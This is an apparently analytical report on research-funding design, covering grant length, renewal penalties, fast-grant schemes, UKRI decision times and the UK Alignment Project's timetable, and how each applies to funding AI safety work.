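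On average, longer grants had no clear effect on the choice of riskier projects, but they did have an effect among tenured professors, who have permanent jobs. Doubling the length of a grant raised the share choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors face a job review on a separate schedule, so a slightly longer grant makes little difference to them.

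Longer grants also made professors, tenured or not, less concerned with speed. Doubling the length lowered the share choosing faster work by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 36%. That might be good in many sciences, since hurried work tends to be worse, but a slower AI safety project is more likely to be overtaken by advances in AI.

Most of these effects are small in practice. Changing a grant's length or size by 15 to 30%, about as much as funders usually consider, moved the professors' choices by only one or two percentage points.

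In a second exercise, the professors saw a short grant and stated how much money would make a longer one equally attractive. On average, they would give up about $57,000 (7%) of a $782,000 grant for one more year. They valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time.

Because each professor in the survey saw a randomly chosen grant, differences in the answers must come from the grants and not from the sort of person who applies for them. However, the survey measures only what professors say they would do when their answers have no consequences. They also had to pick two changes out of five, which shows only their relative priorities, so the survey cannot show whether longer grants lead to more or better research.

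Only 3.3% of the professors completed the survey, so Myers and Tham checked for bias in several ways. The salaries respondents reported matched public records fairly well, and their grants and publications were similar to those of the other professors. Myers and Tham also randomly varied the reminders and rewards to see whether people who needed more persuading gave different answers. They found little sign that these people differed in their preference for more money over more time.

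The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Myers and Tham varied one hypothetical grant for professors who already expected an average of about $430,000 in guaranteed funding over the next five years, whereas HHMI changed the main conditions of a scientist's work. The professors could also spend the hypothetical money on any research project, so the survey offered one of HHMI's freedoms at every grant length. If HHMI's terms did cause much of the difference, the freedom, the lenient first review and the money may have mattered more than the number of years.

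### What happens at renewal

Renewal decisions give scientists a reason to be cautious. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding periods of R01 and similar grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether a grant's papers had very good or very bad results, whether those papers overturned earlier work, whether the scientist had moved away from previous topics, and whether the topics differed from those of others in the field.

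The riskiest tenth of grants, by every measure of risk, was less likely to be renewed than the safest tenth. The gap ranged from 4 percentage points for unusual topics to 11 for work that overturned earlier findings, or roughly a tenth to a quarter of the normal renewal rate. The gap was larger for new investigators. But papers on novel topics improved the chances of renewal, so reviewers seem to accept new subjects more readily than uncertain results.

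Some penalty for risk may be sensible, because many risky projects are bad. But Azoulay and Greenblatt found that among renewed grants, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that more patents cited, which is one reason to think the penalty was too large. They assume that a line of research stays about as risky from one funding period to the next, so their study does not test whether a refusal makes a scientist more cautious afterwards.

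Even a short delay in renewing a grant can lead staff to leave. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes a study of laboratories whose NIH funding lapsed for more than 30 days. At laboratories with only one R01, staff became more likely to leave the university, and personnel earnings fell by 20% relative to similar laboratories without a gap. Laboratories with several NIH grants lost nobody as a result, presumably because they could temporarily pay people from another grant.

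HHMI protects against this by giving investigators it does not renew two years of reduced funding. Even if it paid the full amount in both years, the cost would be two fifths of a five-year term for the 15.5% of investigators it did not renew, or only about 6% of the whole group's five-year budget. A funder that refused a larger share of renewals would spend proportionately more.

### What carries over to AI safety

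All this evidence comes from university scientists, most of them in secure or prestigious jobs. Many AI safety researchers at nonprofits and in small groups have nothing like tenure, so Myers and Tham's result, taken literally, implies that longer grants would do little to make them bolder. But grant length could matter more to a nonprofit researcher than to an untenured professor, because the nonprofit researcher has no tenure decision to prepare for and the grant may be their only job security.

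The lone-grant laboratories in the gap study are probably the closest match to a small AI safety group with one funder, which also has no other grant to fall back on. The biologists who left universities generally lost income, but safety researchers can often earn far more at an AI company, and those who leave for higher pay are unlikely to come back when the money arrives.

Good outside offers also weaken the threat of termination. Manso's model assumes for simplicity that a researcher earns nothing after being dismissed. A researcher with a well-paid alternative has less reason to play safe to keep a grant, but also less reason to stay on one that pays badly. Myers and Tham found that professors who could easily raise money elsewhere cared even more about the size of a grant relative to its length. If safety researchers are similar, a funder that wants to keep them may do better to raise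 salaries than to add a fourth year.

AI safety projects are often shorter than projects in biology, so a shorter grant can count as a long commitment. In Manso's theory, a grant's length matters only because it limits the number of attempts. A three-year grant allows six attempts of six months each. In the numerical example, trying the new method first would then yield 3.725 successes instead of 3, a much bigger advantage than with two attempts.

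That advantage depends on how long a discovery stays useful. If AI progress made the new method worthless after its first two successes, and the researcher returned to the known one, exploring would yield only 3.025 successes. The case for a long commitment therefore gets stronger as experiments get faster, but weaker if discoveries lose their value sooner.

### Committing to a team but not to its plan

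A funder can promise a team three years of salaries without tying it to one project for that time. HHMI takes a similar approach, which it describes as funding "people, not projects". Its first review mainly checks that investigators have taken on new and uncertain work, so changing direction counts in their favour.

Suppose a safety team costs $1 million a year and has funding for three years, but AI progress overtakes its project after the first year. If the funder holds the team to its plan, the funder spends the remaining $2 million on work of little value. If the funder ends the grant, it saves that money but loses the team, and a new team would take nine months to start work, based on the award time assumed earlier. If the funder keeps the team and changing the plan takes three months, it loses about $250,000 worth of work.

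This works only if the team is good at more than one thing. A team that specializes in one technique may have nothing useful to switch to, and ending the grant may then be right. The funder also needs a way to judge the team independently of the overtaken project. HHMI's reviewers read an investigator's five best papers, but a two-year-old safety group may not have five papers.

Funding people has its own risks, because it rewards those who already have a reputation and gives a lot of weight to personal impressions. Nintil quotes Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science funding for over 20 years and thought it proper to visit candidates at home. Weaver described perhaps the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, who had no job because he swore violently and did not bathe. A panel that read only project proposals might well have funded him.

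Most grants fund partly the project and partly the person. Nintil guesses that the NIH's decisions depend about 80% on the project, and HHMI's about 70% on the person. In 2015 the NIH shifted part of its budget towards funding people through the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, which replaces a scientist's project grants with a single, more flexible grant. According to Myers and Tham, it funded scientists for about 30% longer in return for 10 to 20% less money. Some scientists welcomed the stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

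ARIA's cybersecurity teams have a small version of this arrangement, because each contract spans several eight-week targets. A team can therefore miss a few targets and keep its funding, as Manso's theory recommends, but only if ARIA treats a miss as information rather than a reason to stop paying.

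## Fast Grants and the research councils: decisions in days or months

A long or flexible grant doesn't help a team while it is still waiting for a funding decision. The calculations so far have assumed nine months between the application deadline and the start of work. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together seven research councils and two other public funders and has a budget of about £9 billion a year, publishes figures that can be used to check this assumption.

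### Months before the first working day

UKRI's *Our objectives and key results 2026-2027* (2026) gives the median time to decision for applicant-led calls, where researchers propose their own topics, and for targeted calls, where UKRI chooses the subject.

| Type of call | Median in 2025–26 | Target for April 2027 | Target for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-led | 194.5 days | 180 days | 90 days |
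| Targeted | 127 days | 120 days | 60 days |

If AI's time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it grows 2.8-fold while UKRI considers a typical applicant-led proposal, and doubles during a typical targeted call. A successful team must then sign a contract and hire people. The assumed nine months from the deadline would leave an applicant-led team just over two and a half months for both. That assumption is reasonable for Britain, though perhaps a little pessimistic for targeted calls.

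American funders are often slower. The Institute for Progress' *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) puts the review of a typical federal science grant at 9 to 12 months. a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), an account by the founders of a private emergency fund, cites the NIH's range of 200 to 600 days. During a 600-day wait for a decision, AI's time horizon would grow about 24-fold.

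A nine-month wait takes up a fifth of the cycle (the wait plus the grant) for a three-year grant, but 43% for a one-year grant. If a funder cuts its grants from three years to one to keep up with AI but doesn't speed up selection, its teams will spend nearly half of each cycle waiting and write three times as many applications for the same amount of funded time.

Waiting nine months to start a project delays the result by less than nine months, because research tools improve in the meantime. Suppose research productivity doubles every 16 months and the team always uses the latest tools. The 36-month project from the wait calculation then finishes in month 22 if it starts on the day of the deadline, and in about month 26 if it starts nine months later, a delay of four months. If productivity doubles only every 42 months, the delay is about six months. But the team chose its research question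 before the deadline, so the wait still makes the question nine months older when work begins.

UKRI announced its targets on 13 July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. The median decision time for applicant-led calls should fall by two weeks by April 2027 and by another 90 days by 2031. Coe and Salmon, in *UKRI's new strategy*, would not be surprised if even the first step proved difficult, because decision times have recently been getting longer and testing new methods takes staff time before it saves any.

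### Which steps protect something

A council's staff first check that an application is eligible and within the scope of the call. Outside experts then review it, and the applicant may get a chance to respond. A panel usually ranks the remaining proposals, senior staff decide how far down the list the council can afford to fund, and the two sides sign a contract. Each step has a purpose, but applications also wait at each one for somebody to become available.

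| Step | What it protects | What applications wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | reviewers' time | council staff |
| External review | quality | people willing to review, then their reports |
| Applicant's answer | fairness | the applicant |
| Panel | consistent standards across proposals | the next meeting |
| Budget approval | public money | senior staff, sometimes ministers |
| Contract | public money | lawyers and university offices |

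Some of these waits were long during the pandemic. UKRI commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to examine its emergency funding, and *Process review of UKRI's research and innovation response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) reports that staff normally approach four or five people to get three reviews. During the pandemic they sometimes had to approach 20 or 30, partly because so many experts were applying for the same money and so had a conflict of interest.

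Applications also have to wait for the next panel meeting. The Economic and Social Research Council held weekly panels from April to July 2020 and mostly monthly ones afterwards. An application ready at a random time waits, on average, half the interval between panels, so the change added about a week and a half to the typical wait without affecting the quality of the panel's judgement. Funds that award in rounds, as the UK's Alignment Project does, create longer waits for the same reason.

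Budget approval caused the clearest delay. UKRI had committed its original £50 million and needed permission to move another £177 million from elsewhere in its budget. Its executive committee approved the request on 23 July 2020, the responsible department on 13 August, and a minister on 17 August. The Treasury took another six weeks and released only £120 million. Research council staff estimated that well over 100 applications had passed review by then and were waiting for the money. The Treasury had good reason to check a request of that size, but it could have done so before the call opened if anybody had known how large the demand would be.

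External review can also be fast. In 2020 the NIH used outside reviewers for RADx-Tech, a programme to increase the production of COVID-19 tests, and successful applicants received their money after 35 days on average. The Institute for Progress explains that industry experts spent 40 hours a week reviewing for little or no pay, and helped applicants fix weak proposals instead of sending them back. Few reviewers would work that much for so little pay in an ordinary year.

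### Thirty minutes to apply, 48 hours to decide

Fast Grants was a private fund that tried to skip most of these steps. Its founders learned in spring 2020 that leading virologists were waiting for permission to spend their existing grants on the new coronavirus. They opened the fund about ten days after having the idea, at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, with money from technology entrepreneurs and foundations.

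The Fast Grants application took less than half an hour to complete. The fund offered between $10,000 and $500,000 and promised a decision within 48 hours. According to Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to run their own academic laboratory, already be working on something that could help within six months, and need more money to finish it. These conditions left reviewers less to check, because applicants who had already begun their projects had shown that the work could at least be started.

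The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in the first week. They eventually raised over $50 million and made over 260 grants from more than 6,000 applications, a success rate of about 4%. That rate is very low, but each application took only half an hour. With 23 applications per grant, scientists spent a total of less than 12 hours applying for each grant awarded.

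Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, read the applications. The founders estimate that each worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That makes 400 to 800 hours for 6,000 applications, or an average of four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read every application that won money, so the reviewers can have only glanced at many of the others. By comparison, 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically look at a successful NIH application.

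The founders wanted to fund projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding, even if other reviewers disagreed. They worried more about missing important work than about looking silly, and they say they were not trying to optimise for fairness. The fund gave no formal weight to an applicant's university, yet a large share of the money went to the top 20 institutions. The founders took this as a sign of how badly even elite scientists needed funding, but reviewers with a few minutes per application may also favour familiar names.

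Grantees could spend the money on any COVID-19 research. In return they sent a monthly update, which could be a single paragraph, and posted their papers publicly before peer review.

Fast Grants kept its 48-hour promise for only one call, in which it made more than 130 awards. When it reopened in July 2020, it promised an answer within 14 days. It explained that many of the obvious projects were under way by then and the science had advanced, so reading applications more closely was often worth the time. Two-day decisions therefore suited a time when many good projects needed only money.

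Fast Grants supported several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, mainly because university ethics boards were slow to approve them. Similarly, an AI safety team could get a grant in two days and then spend months negotiating access to a company's unreleased models.

### Emergency money from public funders

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) already had two fast grant programs when the pandemic began. RAPID grants are for very urgent research, and EAGER grants are for early work on untested ideas. Congress allows the NSF to award both without external review, so its own staff decide. The Institute for Progress reports that the money usually arrives in less than a month. RAPID grants can be worth up to $200,000 and EAGER grants up to $300,000, and both last one or two years.

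In 2020 the NSF made more than 800 pandemic-related grants worth $140 million, nearly all of them through these two routes. Its grants peaked in May, a month after its call for proposals. The NIH, which by law must seek external review for most of its funding, began accepting proposals in February, but its grants did not peak until September. The NIH spent about ten times as much as the NSF on the pandemic that year, so the comparison is only about how soon research began.

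UKRI tried to speed up its normal process instead. It shortened the application form but kept nearly every step of the assessment, and set a target of two weeks from application to decision. It soon found this impossible and changed the target to six weeks. When Kolarz and colleagues surveyed successful applicants, more than half said they had waited over six weeks, and more than a third said over ten. About a quarter said they had waited roughly as long as in an ordinary year, around four months.

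| Route in 2020 | Who selected | Time to decision or money | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, April | 20 mostly early-career scientists | 48 hours | over 130 |
| Fast Grants, July | the fund's scientific panel | up to 14 days | included in a total of over 260 |
| NSF, mainly RAPID and EAGER | NSF staff | usually under a month | over 800 |
| NIH RADx-Tech | outside experts, many from industry | 35 days on average | 47 in the first phase by January 2021 |
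| UKRI's main COVID-19 calls | outside reviewers, usually with a panel | over 6 weeks in more than half of cases | 653 |

UKRI received more than 6,300 applications, over a third of what it normally receives in a year, and had to process many of them within two or three months. Staff described exhaustion and burnout. But volume explains only part of the delay, because Fast Grants dealt with about as many applications using 20 reviewers and four part-time staff.

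UKRI could have rejected more applications early. The share that staff rejected before review ranged from an estimated 4% at the environmental council to 31% at the engineering and physical sciences council. Around three quarters of all applications went on to full review, and interviewees said many of these were plainly unfundable. Each one still needed reviewers, which delayed good proposals.

The narrower of the two largest calls was faster. In the survey, nobody funded by the Rapid Response scheme, which UKRI ran with the National Institute for Health and Care Research, reported waiting more than ten weeks. The long delays were mostly in the Agile Call, which accepted proposals on almost any aspect of the pandemic and attracted four times as many. A general call for "AI safety research" would probably have similar delays. A call for tests of whether agents hide side tasks, for example,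 would attract fewer applications, and reviewers could compare them more easily.

A funder that wants a result by a certain date apparently has to set the time limit itself. UKRI capped awards at 12 months in the Rapid Response scheme and 18 months in the Agile Call. Applicants could ask for less, but about four fifths of the 303 awards with recorded dates lasted almost exactly 12 or 18 months. Kolarz and colleagues point out that applicants had little reason to consider when somebody would need the answer. They also think the scheme for projects of three to six months, which UKRI added in January 2021, would have been useful much earlier.

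The quickest route was to redirect existing grants. UKRI (2023) describes a process that let researchers switch projects it already funded to COVID-19. Approval took days or weeks, when it normally took much longer. An AI safety funder with 50 running projects may benefit more from a fast procedure for changing them than from a fast procedure for choosing the next five.

### Did speed fund worse work?

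Fast Grants supported some impressive work, including SalivaDirect, a Yale team that showed saliva tests could work as well as nasal swabs. Its founders say it also helped increase American sequencing of virus samples roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. By the middle of that year, about 356 papers had credited the fund. But a funder that makes 260 grants will nearly always have a few successes, and nobody knows how many papers the same scientists would have written without its money.

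The founders surveyed their grantees to find out what difference the grants had made. Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said it had gone faster by a few months. The founders published no response rate or number of replies, so the percentages could describe most of the grantees or only a small minority who were especially grateful. Grantees also have a motive to call a grant essential. The founders think that most would possibly have found the money eventually, and their best guess is that the fund brought some quite important work forward by about six months.

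A survey of grantees leaves out everyone the reviewers rejected, so even a perfect one could not show whether they had chosen well. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, urge funders to compare the people they support with similar people they don't, preferably through randomised experiments. They cite Howell's study of companies that applied for small-business research grants from the US Department of Energy, which found that an early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital.

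Fast Grants could have done something similar with almost no extra work. Its reviewers had thousands of applications and a few minutes for each, so they must have been close to indifferent between many of them. If the fund had drawn lots among the borderline cases, it could later have compared the winners with the losers to measure the effect of the money. To measure the effect of speed, a funder would have to send the same applications through a quick process and a slow one and see which choices turned out better.

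The evidence on the public schemes has the same gap. The Institute for Progress lists successes from RAPID, including the Johns Hopkins dashboard of COVID-19 cases and the first COVID-19 test approved by the American drug regulator, but admits that such examples are not conclusive. Kolarz and colleagues studied UKRI's process, not the research it funded. UKRI's staff, who were judging their own work, mostly thought the assessment had been robust.

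Two foreign funders in the same review noticed problems caused by haste. The German Research Foundation found that proposals were weaker than usual, and partly blamed the short time applicants had to write them. At ZonMw, a Dutch health funder, several quickly selected projects changed their plans after starting because of problems the applicants had not foreseen. Both problems seem to come more from rushed writing than from rushed selection, so a funder could give applicants a reasonable time to write and still decide quickly.

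Slow review is not a reliable standard of quality either. Azoulay and Greenblatt find that the NIH renews risky grants less often, and argue that this probably understates the penalty because their data exclude proposals that reviewers rejected at the first attempt. Fast Grants' rule that one or two enthusiasts were enough would have favoured some of those proposals. Scientists seem to like such a rule in principle. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical proposals. The researchers preferred those on which reviewers disagreed. Following that preference would change the NIH's decisions on about a tenth of the projects near the cut-off.

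The Institute for Progress argues that in a crisis, a funder's success depends on its few biggest wins, and external review mainly screens out bad projects, so the funder should worry less about bad projects and try more things. This argument is persuasive for vaccines, where a failed candidate never reaches a patient, but less so for some AI safety work, where a bad project can do harm as well as waste money. For example, a careless evaluation that finds no danger in a model may lead a company or a government to release it.

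### Letting applicants judge each other

The best direct comparison of a fast method with a slow one comes from trials of distributed peer review, in which the applicants in a funding round review one another's proposals. Astronomers invented it to allocate telescope time. The funder doesn't have to look for reviewers, because applicants agree to review when they apply, and all the reviews can happen at the same time. The method also requires reviews from experts who are applying, who could not review in UKRI's COVID-19 calls.

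RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* describes a trial by the Research on Research Institute and the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder. About 140 proposals in the humanities and cultural studies went through both a conventional panel and distributed review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. Of the proposals the applicants chose for funding, eight in ten also reached the last stage of the panel process. That is considerable agreement, but reaching the last stage is easier than winning funding, and agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either picked the best research.

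Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025) reports that panel review took 13 to 14 weeks, including shortlisting, individual reviews and meetings, while distributed peer review took six. If a safety funder saved the same seven or eight weeks, AI's time horizon would grow about 1.3-fold during the decision instead of about 1.6-fold.

The method does not save labour overall. RoRI found that each person spent about 60% less time on reviewing, or 87% less counting the panel meeting, but there were far more reviewers, and each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total. The work moves from a few overloaded experts to the applicants, most of whom were positive about applying through the same method again, including 83% of those who won funding and 60% of those who did not.

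UKRI's own trial more than halved the review time, according to RoRI, though Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* notes that it covered a single funding opportunity. Since October 2026, UKRI has been extending the method to other calls that attract many applications. It is also testing whether its staff can reject weak proposals before review, which might have spared it much trouble in 2020. For some calls, it is working with universities to limit the number of applications. These limits may only shift the delay to universities, because a university that can submit only a few proposals has to hold its own competition first.

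Distributed review, in which applicants review each other's proposals, would suit AI safety in one respect, because the field is small and many of the qualified reviewers are likely to be applying. But applicants competing for the same money have a reason to mark each other down. They would also see each other's unpublished ideas, and a rival with good AI agents might be able to test one before the funder announced the winners. A funder could reduce both risks by having applicants in one area, such as monitoring, review proposals in another, though the reviewers would then have less expertise in the work they were judging.

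### How much quality speed is worth

Nobody has measured how much quality funders lose by deciding quickly, but one can calculate how much they could lose and still do better than by deciding slowly. Suppose a safety project takes 12 months and companies will eventually produce a similar result. As in the ARIA case, the value of a success then depends on how many months before the companies the grantee delivers. The table compares UKRI's median of 6.4 months for applicant-led calls with Fast Grants' later limit of 14 days and leaves out the time for contracts.

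| Companies would have the result in | Lead after a 6.4-month decision | Lead after a 14-day decision | Success rate the fast funder needs, relative to the slow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | none | 5.5 months | any |
| 24 months | 5.6 months | 11.5 months | 49% |
| 36 months | 17.6 months | 23.5 months | 75% |
| 48 months | 29.6 months | 35.5 months | 83% |

If companies are two years away and half of the slow funder's projects succeed, the fast funder can match it if just under a quarter of its own succeed. Reviewers who spend eight minutes on an application could perhaps choose projects that well. If companies are four years away, the fast funder needs more than 40% of its projects to succeed, and careful review is much more likely to be worth the wait.

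The calculation leaves out any lasting advantages the grantee's version has over a company's, such as independence, which are worth the same whenever they arrive. The more of a project's value comes from these advantages, the less a funder gains by deciding in days. Speed therefore matters most for tests and tools that companies are about to build anyway, and least for theory that no company is working on.

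## The UK Alignment Project: a public safety fund that awards in rounds

The Alignment Project funds research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched it on 30 July 2025. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said at the time that alignment research was moving too slowly for the pace of AI development. AISI planned to choose the winners within ten weeks of the deadline, much faster than research councils normally do. But unlike Fast Grants, the project set a single deadline and compared applications with each other, so anyone who missed it had to wait for another round.

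### Who pays, and for what

The fund began with over £15 million. AISI's partners, listed in the government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), included public bodies such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UKRI and ARIA. Two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), joined as well, along with philanthropic and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The sum was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts the previous year's spending on technical alignment and oversight by Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, at around $12 million, or roughly £9 million. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

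Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the partners may pay more for some projects. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and AISI assigns its own researchers to advise the teams. Companies can apply too, but they may receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

AISI's *Our priority research areas* presents two problems for the fund: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI divided these problems into questions for separate disciplines, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could find a suitable one without reading the whole agenda. It also accepted good ideas from outside the list.

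The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which could make the finished model more predictable. Theory like this loses its value slowly. The Stanford project is more likely to become outdated, because its tests involve changes to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and companies could move to another design.

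### From launch to award

AISI's *How to apply* sets out the planned timetable. The table adds the date of the public announcement and converts the time since launch into doublings of AI's time horizon, at 131 days each.

| Step | Date | Days since launch | Doublings since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and opening of applications | 30 July 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Deadline for short applications | 10 September | 42 | 0.3 |
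| Shortlist (planned) | 17 September | 49 | 0.4 |
| Deadline for full applications (planned) | 15 October | 77 | 0.6 |
| Funding decisions (planned) | 5 to 19 November | 98 to 112 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Start of work (planned) | about 26 November to 17 December | 119 to 140 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Announcement of awards | 19 February 2026 | 204 | 1.6 |
| Start of work, if teams took four weeks from the announcement | 19 March 2026 | 232 | 1.8 |

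The government announced the awards 162 days after the September deadline, although AISI had planned to decide in 56 to 70 days. The actual wait was shorter than the median for UKRI's applicant-led calls but longer than the median for its targeted ones. Some teams may have heard earlier. The government published the announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), at the end of an international AI summit in India, and may have held back the news for the occasion.

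The number of applications probably caused some of the delay. AISI had allowed one week for shortlisting. With over 800 applications, its staff would have had to assess more than 160 per working day.

Even so, the cycle is short for research funding. If work began in mid-March, a one-year project will end about 20 months after the launch, by which time AI's time horizon would have grown about 24-fold. By the end of a two-year project it would have grown about 160-fold, roughly a ninth of the growth over an ordinary three-year grant cycle. It is too soon to judge the round by its results, because one-year projects on this timetable will not report until early 2027.

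### 800 applications and 60 grants

The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and the coalition funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applicants won a grant. The winners came from eight countries. Without a breakdown of applications by country, outsiders can't tell whether the other 34 countries sent weaker proposals or too few to expect a winner.

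By February the fund had grown to £27 million, or at most about £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects. The additional £12 million therefore probably made a big difference to the 101 shortlisted teams.

Most unsuccessful applicants only had to write a short first application. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits its three main parts to 1,200 words in total: 500 on the problem, 500 on the results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. About 700 applicants went no further than this stage. The shortlisted teams then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an AISI researcher, known as a research sponsor. ARIA, by contrast, asked every applicant in its cancelled competition for a long proposal.

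AISI kept sponsors off the final panel so that they could not argue for proposals they had helped to write. But AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) shows that sponsors also reviewed the short applications. So AISI's own researchers rejected seven of every eight applicants based on a few pages, and the independent panel chose from the remaining proposals, most of which succeeded. This process is quick and makes good use of AISI's expertise, but an unusual idea had to appeal to AISI's staff before any outsider on the panel could see it.

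The grant to LawZero, a non-profit developing an AI system designed to be safe, raises a question about independence because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI describes the advisers as guiding the fund's direction and research focus, not as choosing projects. Its rules also require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but AISI did not explain in its announcement how it applied those rules to LawZero.

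### Six weeks' notice

AISI expects most projects to last 6 to 24 months, with a default of one year. For the projects it funds itself, it recommends four to six months, or about one doubling of AI's time horizon. Some partners set their own terms. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is giving four projects $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). CIFAR can therefore check after a year, or nearly three doublings, whether each project's question still matters.

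Very short grants are hard to staff. At AISI's webinar, one applicant complained that starting two weeks after the decision left no time to recruit, and that any hiring delay would use up project time. AISI replied that teams could build recruitment into their timetables or ask to start later. But it won't pay for training, because it expects teams to already have the skills they need. This fits poorly with its wish to attract people who have never worked on alignment, since a mathematician new to the field may need months to learn which problems are open.

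DSIT has published the model agreement for the grants it funds. Under it, the department reviews each project every month and can let it continue, change its budget, set new performance measures, demand improvements or end the grant. If a team makes unsatisfactory progress, fails to start within three months, gives misleading information or becomes insolvent, the department can act against it, including by reclaiming money the team has already spent.

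DSIT can also end the agreement without any of these reasons by giving 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), and so can the grant recipient. DSIT shortened this from the three months in its standard terms. Its legal commitment is therefore about six weeks, whether the project is planned for six months or two years. DSIT also accepts no liability for the cost of laying off staff, and its exit terms are much harsher overall than HHMI's.

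This gives DSIT ample power to end a project that AI progress has overtaken, but no stated rule for when to do so. The monthly reviews measure progress against the agreed targets, so, like ARPA-E's quarterly ratings, they can miss that the targets no longer matter. At the end, AISI checks the final report to see whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes, which doesn't establish whether anyone still needs them.

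The agreement also lets DSIT change the work or the budget with reasonable written notice, while the team may not change the funded activities on its own. If a new model makes an experiment pointless, the team has to persuade its funder before switching to something better. That need not take long, because the research sponsor knows the subject and typically speaks to the team every month, but a sponsor who is busy or unconvinced could delay a sensible change.

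Small organisations may find the payment terms harder than the reviews. DSIT pays monthly in arrears. A team has ten working days after each month to claim what it spent, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. The first payment can arrive two and a half months after work begins, or later if approval is slow. By then, a one-year project with a £450,000 grant would have spent over £90,000. A university can easily cover that, but a new non-profit may not. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

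### The Institute's smaller schemes

AISI had run two other schemes before the Alignment Project. The earlier one, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, covered risks to society from using AI in areas such as hospitals, financial markets and transport. It offered up to £200,000 per project, and AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that 20 of more than 300 applicants won grants, a success rate similar to the Alignment Project's. The research councils managed the selection. More than 150 external reviewers narrowed the field to 82, a panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

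The projects were to run for 12 months. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) includes a question on how to get "phase 2 funding", so AISI intended the first grants as a trial to help it pick which projects to continue. This structure suits a fast-moving field, provided the second phase follows soon after the first.

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security and misuse. AISI's *Grants* allows two to four weeks to shortlist an application, typically two weeks to develop the full proposal, and four weeks to decide. The total is eight to ten weeks, the same as AISI planned for the Alignment Project. But the Challenge Fund's eight to ten weeks start when a team applies, so the team doesn't have to wait for an application deadline.

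AISI also wanted the Challenge Fund to support projects that would not happen without its money. Applying the same condition again at each review would help to catch projects that have been overtaken.

### What a round buys and what it costs

A common deadline makes it easier to treat applicants equally. AISI published its answers to applicants' questions, and the panel could compare proposals with one another before spending the money. Some comparisons are difficult because there is no obvious way to rank an economist's theory of incentives against an experiment on training methods. Reviewing proposals together still prevents weaker early ones from using up the budget before stronger ones arrive.

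Awarding in rounds also suits a coalition of funders. A team could reach more than a dozen funders with one application, when it might otherwise have had to apply to each separately. When new partners brought another £12 million, they could support proposals already on the shortlist without opening a new call.

The main drawback of awarding in rounds is the wait for the next deadline, which averages half the interval between rounds, as it does with panel meetings. The table adds this wait to the ten weeks AISI planned for a decision and to the 23 weeks that passed before it announced the awards.

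| Rounds | Average wait for a deadline | Total with a 10-week decision | Total with a 23-week decision | Doublings in the slower case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 6 months | 8.3 months | 11.3 months | 2.6 |
| Every six months | 3 months | 5.3 months | 8.3 months | 1.9 |
| Every three months | 1.5 months | 3.8 months | 6.8 months | 1.6 |
| No fixed deadline | none | 2.3 months | 5.3 months | 1.2 |

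Moving from yearly to quarterly rounds would save four and a half months on average, more than the three months AISI would have saved by keeping to its timetable. Quarterly rounds would take more organising, but 800 applications spread over a year would still give 200 per round, which is enough to compare.

All this assumes that the next round takes place. In February 2026, AISI and the government both promised a second round for the summer. AISI later wrote on the fund's main page, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there. If no round opens before January 2027, a team that narrowly missed the first deadline will have waited almost 16 months, during which AI's time horizon would have grown about 12-fold. AISI had also told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their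 proposals for a later round, and some may have put off looking for money elsewhere.

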